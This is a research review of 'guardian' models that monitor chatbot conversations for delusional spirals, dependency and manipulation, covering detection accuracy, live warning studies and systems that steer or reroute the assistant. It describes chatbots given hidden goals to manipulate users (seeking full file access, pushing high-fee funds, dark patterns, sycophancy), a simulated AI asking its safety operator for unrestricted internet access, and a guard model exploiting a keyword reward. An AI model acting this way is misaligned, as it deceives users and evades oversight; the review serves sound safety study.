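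Detailed instructions helped more in Chen and colleagues' study than in SHIELD. When the models had only the names of the categories, 52% to 60% of the kinds of delusion they assigned were correct. With definitions, examples and rules for when not to use a label, 67% to 75% were correct. Those rules may explain the difference from SHIELD, whose longer prompt mainly explained what to look for. Having the models debate their disagreements made them less accurate on ambiguous transcripts, because they settled on an answer too soon. Voting therefore looks safer than debate for a guardian that uses several models.

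Every speaker in the study had at least moderate persecutory thoughts, so the study didn't measure how often the models would raise false alarms about other people. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, included posts from a wider range of people. Their DelusionScore is a simple classifier that converts a text into 384 numbers representing its meaning and estimates the probability that the text is delusion-related. They trained it on 3,000 Reddit posts, half from forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling detached from reality, and half from forums on subjects such as cooking, home repair, engineering and physics. Its F1 score was 0.91 on posts it had not seen.

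The labels came from the forums, however. When two people read 100 of the posts, their verdicts matched the forum labels 80% of the time. DelusionScore may partly be detecting the subject of a post. Someone who calmly describes a past episode of paranoia could score high. A user who has come to believe, with a chatbot's help, in a method for travelling faster than light could score low, because the post reads like one from a physics forum. Moore and colleagues found theories of this kind in many of their harmful logs, so missing them would be a serious gap.

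### One turn or the whole conversation

SHIELD evaluates one exchange at a time, while Rath and colleagues' chaperone processes the whole conversation again after each message. Neither team compared the two approaches on its own system, so the evidence for either is indirect.

One reason not to judge turns separately is that false alarms accumulate over a conversation. If a guardian judges each reply with SHIELD's specificity of 94.9% and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation with 20 replies is 1 − 0.949²⁰, or about 65%. Errors within a conversation tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but a guardian that acts on any single flag will still interrupt many long, harmless conversations.

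As a compromise, Shimgekar and colleagues suggest scoring each turn and following the trend. They had a model imitate Reddit users, based on five of each person's posts, in 34-turn conversations with three chatbots. DelusionScore rose steadily when the model imitated people from the delusion-related forums, but stayed level or fell when it imitated similar people from other forums. A guardian that follows a trend can ignore one odd message. But the imitating model had instructions to stay consistent with the person's posts, so some of the rise may come from the imitation rather than the chatbot's influence.

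Chatbot conversations can deteriorate in different ways. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) covers 810 simulated mental health conversations, in which concerning behaviour by the chatbot increased on average as the conversation went on. The conversations fell into four groups: some never became concerning, some deteriorated gradually, some went wrong just after the first turn and stayed that way, and some got worse and then recovered. A guardian that waited for a rising trend would suit the gradual cases but be slow to catch those that went wrong early. In a conversation that recovers, it might warn the user just as the chatbot was correcting itself.

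*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models how users and chatbots reinforce false beliefs in real conversations. The strongest influence it found was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages. Once an assistant has endorsed a belief, it tends to keep endorsing it, which is a reason to look closely at its early replies. The paper recommends safeguards that detect gradual escalation, and tests of whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply. A guardian could check for recovery by recording each belief the assistant endorses and whether it later withdraws the endorsement.

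Researchers could test such a guardian on the real conversations in *DelusionEval* (2026), which draws on the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, cut into 589 distinct conversation histories. The paper uses these histories to test how current chatbots behave, with another model judging the behaviour, and finds that the chatbots still show patterns typical of spirals. Running a guardian on the same histories would show how early it raises a flag. Because all 18 people reported a spiral, the test would mostly show what the guardian misses, and measuring false alarms would also require ordinary long conversations.

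### Who decides what the right answer is?

Each of these scores measures agreement with someone's labels. SHIELD's labels came from one clinician. Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge that their team was mostly male and European, with backgrounds in psychiatry and neuroscience, and that society has not agreed on proper boundaries for AI companions. More annotators would not settle whether a nightly conversation with a chatbot is a comfort or a dependency, because that depends partly on the rest of the person's life and what they want from the conversation.

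Transcripts rarely contain the facts needed to identify a delusion, even though delusion seems more objective. Chen and colleagues follow the American Psychiatric Association in describing delusions as fixed, false beliefs that people hold with strong conviction and that resist counterevidence. If a woman tells an assistant that her neighbour is filming her, the guardian can't check whether the belief is false. If she has never mentioned it before, the guardian can't determine whether the belief is fixed either. A man might write the same message, that God has told him to leave his job, at the start of a psychotic episode or after praying about the decision for a year with the support of his church.

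Fiction and roleplay cause a similar difficulty. A guardian could ask the user whether the conversation is a story, but a story can turn into sincere belief, as it did for one participant in the Stanford study. The guardian would therefore have to ask repeatedly, interrupting users who are probably only writing fiction.

Extraordinary scientific claims have also become a less reliable sign of delusion. A few years ago, someone who said a chatbot had helped them solve a famous open problem was almost certainly wrong. Models now contribute to real solutions of such problems, so a guardian that treated the claim alone as evidence of delusion would flag some sound work.

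A guardian might do better to look at how the user and assistant handle a claim than to judge whether the claim is true. It may be unable to follow a proof, but it can detect whether the assistant called the proof correct without checking it, dismissed an error the user had noticed, or told the user that experts would try to suppress the result. It can also detect whether anyone has suggested showing the proof to a mathematician or checking each step with software. These signs don't establish whether a belief is true, and a careless user may still be right. But they appear in the conversation, so two people reading it have a reasonable chance of agreeing about them.

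## Do warnings change what users decide?

Warnings from a second model can change what people decide, at least in short experiments. SHIELD's developers never tested whether users would heed its warnings, but two later teams showed live warnings to people talking to a manipulative assistant. With a warden monitoring the conversation, the assistant achieved its hidden goal in 30.4% of conversations, compared with 65.4% without one. With dismissable warnings from AI Watchdog, people followed 53.7% of steered recommendations, down from 71.7%. It is less clear why the warnings worked. Few of AI Watchdog's users reported any manipulation, and other experiments suggest that a general reminder to be wary can have much of the same effect.

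### The warden study

Wachowiak and colleagues recruited 120 people online and gave each four decisions to talk through with an AI assistant. The assistant had a hidden goal in two of the decisions, chosen at random, and was honest in the other two. Some participants also had a warden, which could send them a private note after each of the assistant's messages. The assistant ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the warden on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model with no special training.

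The warden's prompt told it to intervene only when it saw clear signs of manipulation, such as false urgency, guilt or pressure that grew after the user resisted. It was to stay silent if its concerns were speculative. Each note gave a risk level, a warning of two or three sentences and one concrete action.

| Scenario | Hidden goal | Fall in the assistant's success with a warden | Effect of the warden when the assistant was honest |
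|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Get the weaker candidate hired | 19 points (not significant) | Mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering |
| File access | Get access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points | Users offered narrower access |
| Board pitch | Get the user to back a risky strategy | 38 points | More users made the better choice |
| Investment | Sell a fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points | Users became too cautious |

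Each participant encountered a hidden goal in only two conversations, so each scenario had roughly 30 such conversations with a warden and 30 without. The hiring result may therefore reflect a real but smaller effect that the study was too small to confirm. Wachowiak and colleagues counted a success whenever the final decision matched the hidden goal, so the 65.4% and 30.4% both include people who would have made that choice anyway. The difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

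In the published examples, the notes often included advice about the decision as well as a warning. In one note, a participant read that expected value was the best basis for choosing a fund and that they should stick to their calculations. Another note included the point that a website project doesn't require access to someone's whole home directory. Both are good advice, and a person could follow either without concluding that the assistant was manipulative. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having a second, honest adviser. Researchers could measure how much by adding a control group whose second adviser discusses the decision but never mentions manipulation.

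When the assistant was honest, the warden reduced the share of participants who made the right decision, such as hiring the stronger candidate, by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The warden improved decisions in the board pitch, so the average loss across the other three scenarios was larger. In the investment scenario, some participants already wanted to avoid the worst outcome, and the warden reinforced this by treating the assistant's emphasis on expected returns as possible manipulation. Yet it had told a participant with a dishonest broker to rely on expected returns. The warden may tend to oppose whatever the assistant recommends, which helps when the assistant is dishonest but does harm when it is honest.

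The loss in the file access scenario is less worrying because participants rarely refused the honest assistant outright. They usually offered to upload a particular file or paste in the text it needed, which is sensible with any assistant.

Participants who had a warden rated it 3.9 out of 5 for trust, 4.0 for being understandable and predictable, and 3.8 for reliability and competence. They gave these ratings before the researchers told them about the hidden goals, so the ratings are poor evidence that the notes were accurate.

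In some conversations, the dishonest assistant also received the participant's personality scores and answers about their experience with investing, programming and chatbots. This information did not significantly increase its success in any scenario. The estimated effects ranged from a 19-point fall in hiring to a 20-point rise in the board pitch, so the study was probably too small to show whether the information helped.

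### The same idea in simulation

Wachowiak and colleagues built COAX-Bench to try more designs than they could test on people. It is a set of 14 scenarios in which a language model plays the user. In one, a sales representative tries to sell a charity a $1,200 plan when the $700 plan is enough. In another, an AI system confined to a test environment asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. The researchers ran 16,212 simulated conversations with models from seven families.

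Dishonest agents achieved their goals in 34.7% of conversations without a warden and in 12.3% with one. Good decisions with honest agents fell by 14.8 points, a considerably larger drop than in the user study.

Most of the benefit came from having any warden at all, even one less capable than the agent it was watching. A warden no more capable than the simulated user cut the dishonest agents' success rate to 13.5%, while one as capable as the agent cut it to 10.8%. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, offered one of the two best trade-offs between stopping dishonest agents and leaving honest ones alone.

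The researchers also tried replacing the warden with a sceptical system prompt that told the simulated user to watch for urgency, guilt and flattery, ask for evidence, and delay a decision if unsure. This prompt was competitive with the wardens, although several did better. In a separate test, the warden could send only a fixed notice that the conversation was risky. Dishonest agents succeeded 23 points more often than when the warden could explain its concern and recommend what to do.

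A warden that sent only high-risk notes might raise fewer false alarms and be much less disruptive. The warden sent more than twice as many high-risk notes about dishonest agents as about honest ones, but medium-risk notes were 15 points more common with honest agents. Dropping the medium-risk notes would also remove whatever protection they give against dishonest agents.

Simulated users were poor substitutes for people when Wachowiak and colleagues reran the user study's four scenarios with language models as the users. The models were somewhat harder to manipulate than people, and they followed the warden's advice extremely closely when the agent was dishonest. The warden's effect on models was similar to its effect on people only in the investment scenario. Individual models also tended to make the same decision across runs. A simulated user that follows nearly every note probably exaggerates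 how much the notes' wording matters. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend the benchmark for comparing wardens, but warn against using it to estimate how easily people can be manipulated.

### The AI Watchdog experiment

Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave 150 people two tasks to complete with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The first was to plan a week in Paris, and the second was to research the pros and cons of social media for a presentation at work. The chatbot's instructions called for a dark pattern on ten of its 28 turns, two of each kind:

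- sycophancy, such as praising the user's taste before making a suggestion;
- brand bias, such as describing one hotel warmly and its rival in a single plain sentence;
- anthropomorphism, such as claiming to remember the smell of fresh bread;
- sneaking, which means bringing in a topic the user never raised as though it followed naturally;
- harmful advice, such as putting clients' names in the presentation.

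After each of these turns, the participant had to choose. The favoured hotel, for instance, had a lower Google rating and a higher price than its rival, and participants could follow links to check. Two of the researchers coded a random sample of 150 turns without seeing the script. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 turns that were supposed to contain one, and in only 2 of the other 99.

AI Watchdog appeared beside the chat as a cartoon dog. When its classifier detected a dark pattern, the dog barked, named the suspected pattern and asked a question to make the user think again. It didn't tell the user what to choose.

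To select the classifier, the researchers compared nine openly available models on 90 turns each. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with the script 92% of the time, but agreement fell to about 80% during the experiment. People who saw the dismissable warnings received about 13 each, roughly four of them on turns scripted to have no dark pattern. Since the human coders found very little unplanned manipulation, most of those four were probably false alarms.

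Even 80% probably overstates how well the classifier would work on ordinary chatbots, which do not follow instructions that a guardian's designers have read. The classifier's definitions closely matched the instructions that produced the dark patterns. For example, the chatbot's instructions suggested calling the user's idea "a really smart way to approach it", and the classifier's definition of sycophancy gave "That's the smartest approach!" as an example.

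The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. Two groups read a briefing on dark patterns before they started, and one of these also had to write an example. Two other groups received warnings during the conversation. One group could dismiss the warnings, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

| Group | Steered recommendations followed | Manipulative turns reported by participants |
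|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Dismissable warnings | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warnings significantly reduced compliance compared with no intervention (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). The p-values were 0.073 for the briefings and 0.147 for the warnings that required a reply. These results don't establish that dismissable warnings are better than the alternatives. Compliance was lower with dismissable warnings than with those that required a reply, but not significantly (p = 0.194), and a larger experiment might well find that briefings help.

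Poonsiriwong and colleagues' main preregistered outcome was whether participants would report manipulative turns by clicking an icon, and no intervention significantly increased reporting. Compliance was a secondary outcome. Their first hypothesis was that all four interventions would both increase reporting and reduce compliance. They call this hypothesis "partially supported" in one place and "not supported" in another, and the second description is accurate.

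Lower compliance doesn't always mean a better decision. Someone who accepts a reasonable suggestion after an empty compliment has made no mistake, but the experiment still counted this as compliance. The hotel choice is a clearer case because one option was worse on both rating and price. Half of the control group (about 15 people) chose it, compared with 13% (about 4) of those with dismissable warnings. The researchers also counted unanswered questions as refusals, and participants left 54 of the 300 end-of-task choices unanswered. If people who had received a dozen warnings were more likely to skip the last question, part of the measured resistance would reflect fatigue.

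### Resistance without recognition

Across all five groups, 80% of participants reported no manipulative turns. Icon clicks may understate what they noticed, because clicking takes effort and there is little reason to report a message the guardian has already flagged. But at the end, the researchers also asked participants to rate how present dark patterns had been, on a scale from 1 to 7. The group with dismissable warnings averaged 3.12, slightly below the control group's 3.51. People who had seen about 13 warnings followed fewer of the steered recommendations but were no more convinced that the chatbot was manipulative.

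In other results, too, participants who noticed manipulation did not necessarily resist it. Those who did better on a test of spotting misinformation reported more manipulative turns, but they were no less likely to follow the chatbot's recommendations. Participants reported anthropomorphism more often than any other pattern, in 14% of cases, and still followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with it. Claims to have human memories may be easy to notice because they are odd, but they give the user no particular reason to reject a restaurant the chatbot recommends.

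An experiment on shopping found the opposite combination, in which people recognised the influence a little better but did not resist it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let people choose an e-book from a large catalogue with a chatbot's help. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and told the chatbot to promote them. In one group, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 55.5% in a group that was warned in advance and saw "Sponsored" labels. The difference was not statistically significant. The warning and labels roughly doubled participants' accuracy at identifying the promoted books, from 17.9% to 35.1%.

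The options users were offered may explain part of the contrast. A book sponsored at random can be as good as any other, so a reader who knows about the sponsorship may reasonably choose it anyway. The hotel in the AI Watchdog experiment was worse and more expensive, so anyone who looked again had a reason to change their mind.

A warning that states the problem plainly can increase both recognition of manipulation and resistance to it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, an interface labelled the manipulative replies and offered to highlight the relevant phrase, name the tactic and explain the hidden incentive. Those without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those with it. The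 people who had the interface also rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical. AI Watchdog only named a suspected pattern and asked a question, which may be why its users didn't become more aware of manipulation.

People seldom confronted the chatbot, even with DISARM's labels on the screen. They offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged its motives in 4.6%. Their stated intention to act on the advice also fell less than their opinion of the chatbot did. To judge whether a guardian works, its developers therefore have to measure what users decide rather than what they say in the conversation or how suspicious they become.

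### Accurate warnings or general wariness?

AI Watchdog's false alarms are a reason to doubt that it worked by drawing attention to the right replies. Someone who sees 13 warnings in 28 turns may become more careful about everything the chatbot suggests. The experiment could have partly tested this, because participants also made choices after some of the neutral turns. If the warnings made people generally wary, they should also have accepted fewer suggestions in those turns. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report no results for these choices.

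Making people generally wary of a chatbot can substantially reduce how much it changes their political views. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans in two studies discussed political questions with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warnings reduced attitude change by about 48%. In the second study, one group also learned which position the chatbot would argue for, but this made no significant difference. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, although neither estimate is precise.

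A notice's effect can depend on what it discloses. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a persuasive chatbot about a policy. The chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points without a notice and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Almost everyone remembered the label, but it gave them little new information because nearly all participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the notice also disclosed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and quoted its instructions.

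The results of these two experiments are consistent if the important message is that the chatbot may be trying to persuade the user. A label without that message has no effect, and naming the chatbot's exact position may add little to it. A guardian's first warning conveys that message even if it flags the wrong sentence.

DISARM offers some evidence about what accurate warnings could achieve, because its labels didn't depend on a detector. The manipulative chatbot planned each tactic before writing its reply, and the interface displayed the plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried an ordinary classifier, but its agreement with two human coders was close to chance. The accurate labels reduced the shift in beliefs by 78%, more than the general warnings did in the political studies. But the studies differed in their topics, chatbots and measures, and the users who saw DISARM's labels also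 saw a general notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. No group saw only that notice, so it is unclear how much the detailed labels added.

Neither the warden study nor the AI Watchdog experiment can separate the effect of a warning's content from the effect of its mere presence, because the comparison group in both had no guardian. Wachowiak and colleagues acknowledge this. They also tested fixed notices on simulated users, but those users were so obedient that the results tell us little about people. In AI Watchdog, briefings reduced compliance by about 12 points, compared with 18 for dismissable warnings, so general preparation might account for much of the effect. With 30 people in each group, however, the difference could easily be chance.

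The warden study doesn't rule out general wariness as an explanation, even though the warden reduced dishonest assistants' success by 35 points and honest assistants' success by only 8.6. The facts participants had in front of them favoured the honest assistant's recommendation, so a wary participant who went back to the candidates' profiles or the funds' payoffs could have rejected the bad advice and accepted the good advice without learning anything from the notes.

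An experiment could separate these explanations by adding three groups. One would have a guardian that was visible but silent, another would receive the same number of warnings at random points, and a third would read a general notice before starting. If accurate warnings did no better than random ones, there would be little reason to build a better classifier. The general notice is an especially important comparison because it costs almost nothing and doesn't require anyone to read the conversation. But it also applies to honest assistants, so it might make people reject accurate information they need. Orchinik and Rand's studies don't show whether this happens, because their chatbots were always trying to persuade.

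### Timing and friction

Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected warnings that required a written reply to work best. Earlier research on single decisions had found that people rely less on bad AI advice when they have to stop and think. The experiment's comparison of these warnings with dismissable ones was inconclusive, but the extra work showed no benefit, so a dismissable warning is the more sensible starting point. In a long conversation, writing a reply about every second turn may use up the attention a person needs to examine the recommendation. It might also lead people to justify a choice they were already inclined to make. The experiment tested neither explanation.

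Smith and colleagues reached a similar design through 12 interviews about an early version of DISARM. That version had a permanent panel listing every tactic so far, which interviewees found overwhelming and rarely used. They preferred small labels directly under the replies, with details available on request. Some also saw the first notice before they had finished reading the reply that triggered it. The final version shows one mandatory notice after the chatbot's third reply, delayed long enough for the user to read that reply, and leaves the rest optional.

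Waiting for the assistant's third reply gave the interface examples to show, but the user may already have decided by then. The warden could send a note after the first reply. The researchers did not compare early and late warnings, so the best time to warn is unknown, and it probably depends on the decision. A warning about a hotel is useful until the user books it, and a warning about a message to an estranged friend is useful only until the user sends it.

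People are also likely to pay less attention to warnings as they get used to them. The AI Watchdog study lasted 30 to 40 minutes and the DISARM study about 30, too short to measure this. If a guardian issued 13 warnings in every long conversation, users would probably start ignoring them within days. Accuracy may therefore matter more over months than it did in these experiments, since a guardian that raises few false alarms can interrupt less often.

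### From short tasks to everyday use

Participants in both guardian studies talked to an unfamiliar assistant about a task the researchers had set, and the manipulation was certain to happen. In ordinary use, opportunities for manipulation may be rare. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a custom chatbot for several weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation.

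The covert version had little effect largely because basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage discussion of it, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned it. A guardian watching these users could have prevented only a tiny average change, however good its warnings were. This limit applies less to shopping or investment advice, where the user raises the subject and asks for a recommendation. It may not apply at all to delusional spirals and dependency, because the user keeps returning to the subject.

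Neither guardian study tested delusion or dependency. The closest evidence concerns flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For one group, the banner added that this can harm relationships and well-being. Both warnings reduced trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but neither significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

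The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the title suggests. The warnings reduced trust by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and the results are consistent with an effect of up to about 0.2 on how right people felt. But the best estimates of that effect were below 0.1, compared with 0.25 for the notice that disclosed the chatbot's purpose in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study. If warnings do work less well against flattery, it may be because flattery concerns the user rather than an outside question. The banners didn't reduce the feeling of being understood and cared for, which may be what persuades people.

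This result is discouraging for guardians that only warn, because people in a delusional spiral or a dependent relationship with a chatbot often seek its agreement. They may also have talked to it for months, and they may have no better-rated hotel or higher-paying fund to check its answer against. A guardian could do more than a fixed banner by pointing to the sentence where the assistant took the user's side without asking what the other person would say. None of these experiments tested such a warning on a personal conflict, a delusion or a growing dependency.

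## Can a guardian correct the assistant instead of warning the user?

A guardian can send its judgement to the assistant instead of the user. The assistant then changes what it says, and the user has no warning to read or ignore. This could suit people who want the assistant to agree with them, because it removes the flattery instead of labelling it. In September 2025, OpenAI began using a related method, moving sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model, and many users objected when they discovered the switching. There is little evidence that correction helps people, and it comes from simulated patients and ratings of chatbot replies.

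### EmoAgent's simulated patients

*EmoAgent* has two parts. EmoEval measures whether a chatbot worsens a vulnerable user's mental health, and EmoGuard tries to prevent this. Testing on real patients could harm them, so EmoEval has GPT-4o play the patient. Each simulated patient follows the kind of profile that cognitive behavioural therapists draw up, which describes a patient's beliefs and habits of thought. Two clinical psychologists wrote the profiles, inspired by summaries of therapy sessions.

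Each test has three steps:

1. The patient fills in a questionnaire. For depression this is the PHQ-9, nine questions about the past two weeks with a total score from 0 to 27. For delusion it is the Peters Delusions Inventory, which covers unusual beliefs and how distressing, absorbing and convincing they are. For psychosis it is a self-report version of the PANSS, which covers symptoms such as hallucinations and emotional withdrawal.
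2. The patient talks to a chatbot for ten rounds. After the third round, another model can change the subject and steer towards topics on which the chatbot might misbehave.
3. The patient fills in the same questionnaire again, this time with the conversation as context.

The developers tested four popular characters on the companion platform Character.AI, including Alex Volkov, a domineering chief executive, and Possessive Demon, a man under a demon's control. They ran 24 conversations per condition with each character in each of two reply styles. Depression scores rose in 34% of conversations in one style and 45% in the other. Psychosis scores rose in 48% and 40%, and delusion scores in 92% and 95%.

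Even a one-point rise counted as deterioration. There was no comparison group of patients who talked to a neutral chatbot or just answered the questions twice, so it is unclear how much of the rise the characters caused. A real person's answers about the past two weeks should hardly change after ten rounds of chat.

### EmoGuard's four modules

EmoGuard reads the conversation every three turns. Its Emotion Watcher module assesses the user's mood, its Thought Refiner assesses the user's reasoning, and its Dialog Guide suggests how the character played by the assistant could respond to the user's concerns. A fourth module, the Manager, combines their findings into one short piece of advice that suits the character's personality and sends it to the assistant. The user sees only the replies that follow. In one published example, the character Alex Volkov leaves out a dismissive remark but keeps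 his commanding manner.

EmoGuard also learns from failures. Once every patient has discussed every topic, the system selects the conversations after which scores rose past a threshold. A model playing a psychologist identifies what went wrong, such as a phrase that unsettled the patient, and the system adds these lessons to the modules' instructions.

| Chatbot | What counts as deterioration | Without EmoGuard | With EmoGuard |
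|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Volkov, Character.AI | Depression score up by 5 or more | 9.4% | 0% |
| Possessive Demon, Character.AI | Depression score up by 5 or more | 4.2% | 0% |
| Sukuna, a sadistic character run on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini | Any rise in depression, delusion or psychosis score | 46% to 71% | Less than half the original rate, after tuning |

The two zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The developers chose Alex Volkov and Possessive Demon because 29.2% and 8.3% of their conversations, respectively, had produced a five-point rise in the earlier test. The unguarded rates were much lower the second time, and *EmoAgent* doesn't explain why. Chance is a likely reason, since the developers had picked characters for their high rates in only 24 conversations each. If the second test was equally small, the fall from 4.2% to zero is a difference of one conversation.

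The Sukuna results involve much higher rates, so chance is less of a problem. But EmoGuard produced only a moderate reduction there until the developers tuned it. *EmoAgent* describes no separate set of patients for the final test, so the modules may have been partly tuned to the same patients used to test them.

Simulated patients also can't show whether anyone would feel better. GPT-4o plays the patient, answers the questionnaire and reviews what went wrong. It probably gives lower scores after a kinder conversation. If so, the test largely measures whether the chatbot sounded kind. A gentler Alex Volkov might keep a lonely user talking longer, reducing distress over ten rounds but increasing dependency over several months. The developers rule out drawing conclusions about real patients from the simulations. Before anyone deploys the system, they want expert review and a way for people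 to step in during emergencies.

### GuardAdvisor: a note with every flag

EmoGuard can leave up to three bad replies uncorrected before it gives any advice. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster design, GuardAdvisor, which checks each query and can change the answer to it. Guard models usually block a query that fails the check and return a fixed refusal. GuardAdvisor instead returns a label, "harmful" or "harmless", and a short explanation, which the system adds to the query before the assistant answers.

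Some harmless queries get a note too. A request for live weather in Paris gets a note that the assistant may not have access to live data. If the text is garbled, the note can include a clean version. All other harmless queries go to the assistant unchanged.

Huang and colleagues built GuardAdvisor from a small general-purpose model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They collected about 208,000 queries from more than 55 public datasets and had another model, DeepSeek-R1, write an explanation for each label. In the first stage of training, GuardAdvisor learned to imitate these labels and explanations, which made it overcautious. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, GuardAdvisor wrote several answers to each query, and a judging model gave an answer 1 point if the label was right and the explanation supported it, and 0 otherwise. A simpler reward based on keywords had failed because the model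 could earn it by labelling a query harmless and then explaining why it was dangerous.

| Guard model | Errors on harmless queries | Errors on harmful queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 43% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 36% | 6% |
| WildGuard | 8% | 11% |
| Granite Guardian | 8% | 11% |
| GuardAdvisor after the first stage | 31% | 2% |
| GuardAdvisor after both stages | 5% | 14% |

The second stage cut false alarms sharply but made GuardAdvisor miss far more harmful queries. Its average accuracy is almost the same as that of WildGuard and Granite Guardian, so it has mostly traded false alarms for missed harmful queries, much as a stricter threshold for flagging would.

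Huang and colleagues also conclude that GuardAdvisor substantially reduces needless refusals. There is good reason to expect this, because the assistant can still answer when a false alarm produces a note. But they did not publish a refusal rate. Their evidence is the lower error rate on harmless queries and two examples. In one, a user asks for a sex scene on a train and the assistant offers a romantic version without explicit detail. In the other, it answers a factual question about intercourse. An older guard model refused both. A note could also make an assistant refuse something it would otherwise have answered, and two examples can't show how often that happens.

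Advice can also make answers worse. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer queries with and without notes, and a judging model compared the answers. On garbled queries, the judging model picked the answer with GuardAdvisor's note 63% of the time and the answer without it 34% of the time. When GPT-4o wrote the notes, those figures were 39% and 59%, so the assistant evidently used some of the unhelpful advice.

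It may also ignore good advice. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter:

risk with advice ≤ risk with a gate + β

Here β is the largest chance that the assistant gives an unsafe answer despite a warning. They argue that a clear explanation makes β very small, but they give no measurement of it.

GuardAdvisor looks for toxic requests, privacy violations and attempts to trick the assistant, but never reads the assistant's reply. It would therefore pass the café owner's message and do nothing about the flattery in the reply. A version that protected his reasoning would have to read the reply before he did, which would take longer. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GuardAdvisor added only 2% to 10% to the average response time, partly because it took about 22 milliseconds per query and few queries required a second answer. A guardian that waited for a full draft and then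 had the assistant rewrite it would roughly double the wait for every reply it flagged.

### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's router would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI's tests had shown that they followed safety guidelines more consistently. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the router already chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools required and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

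OpenAI trained the general router partly on which answers users preferred and when they switched models. User preferences could be a poor guide to protecting users' reasoning, because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations that might distort their beliefs. OpenAI hasn't explained whether distress detection relied on the same signals.

By late September the scope was broader. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a test in which the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Each switch was temporary and applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

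Some users had already noticed the rerouting. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, one of them, Lex, traced rerouted prompts to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had never documented. The technology site The Decoder, citing Lex's review, reported that the router often rerouted harmless emotional or personal messages, as well as questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness. One user's tests don't give a false alarm rate, but they suggest that the router reacted to emotional subjects as well as acute distress.

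TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes subscribers' anger at paying for one model and receiving another. On OpenAI's forum, a subscriber asked in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* for a way to opt out or lock a chat to GPT-4o. Others found the switching patronising and complained that rules meant for children were spreading to adults.

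According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, on 3 October and began routing these conversations to it instead. OpenAI had found that the updated model handled them as well as the reasoning model and answered sooner. Later that month, OpenAI reported that replies falling short of its mental health guidelines had become 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies in difficult test conversations rose from 27% to 93% for delusion, psychosis and mania, and from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance.

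Those test scores compare two versions of the same model, so they measure the effect of retraining, not routing. Clinicians' ratings of GPT-5 and GPT-4o come closer to showing what the router did for someone who had chosen GPT-4o. In difficult conversations, the new GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o for mental health, 42% fewer for emotional reliance and 52% fewer for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI says the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Moving a conversation to the newer model therefore probably improved the replies, if the router had identified the conversation correctly. OpenAI has not published how often the router did so, or what happened to the users.

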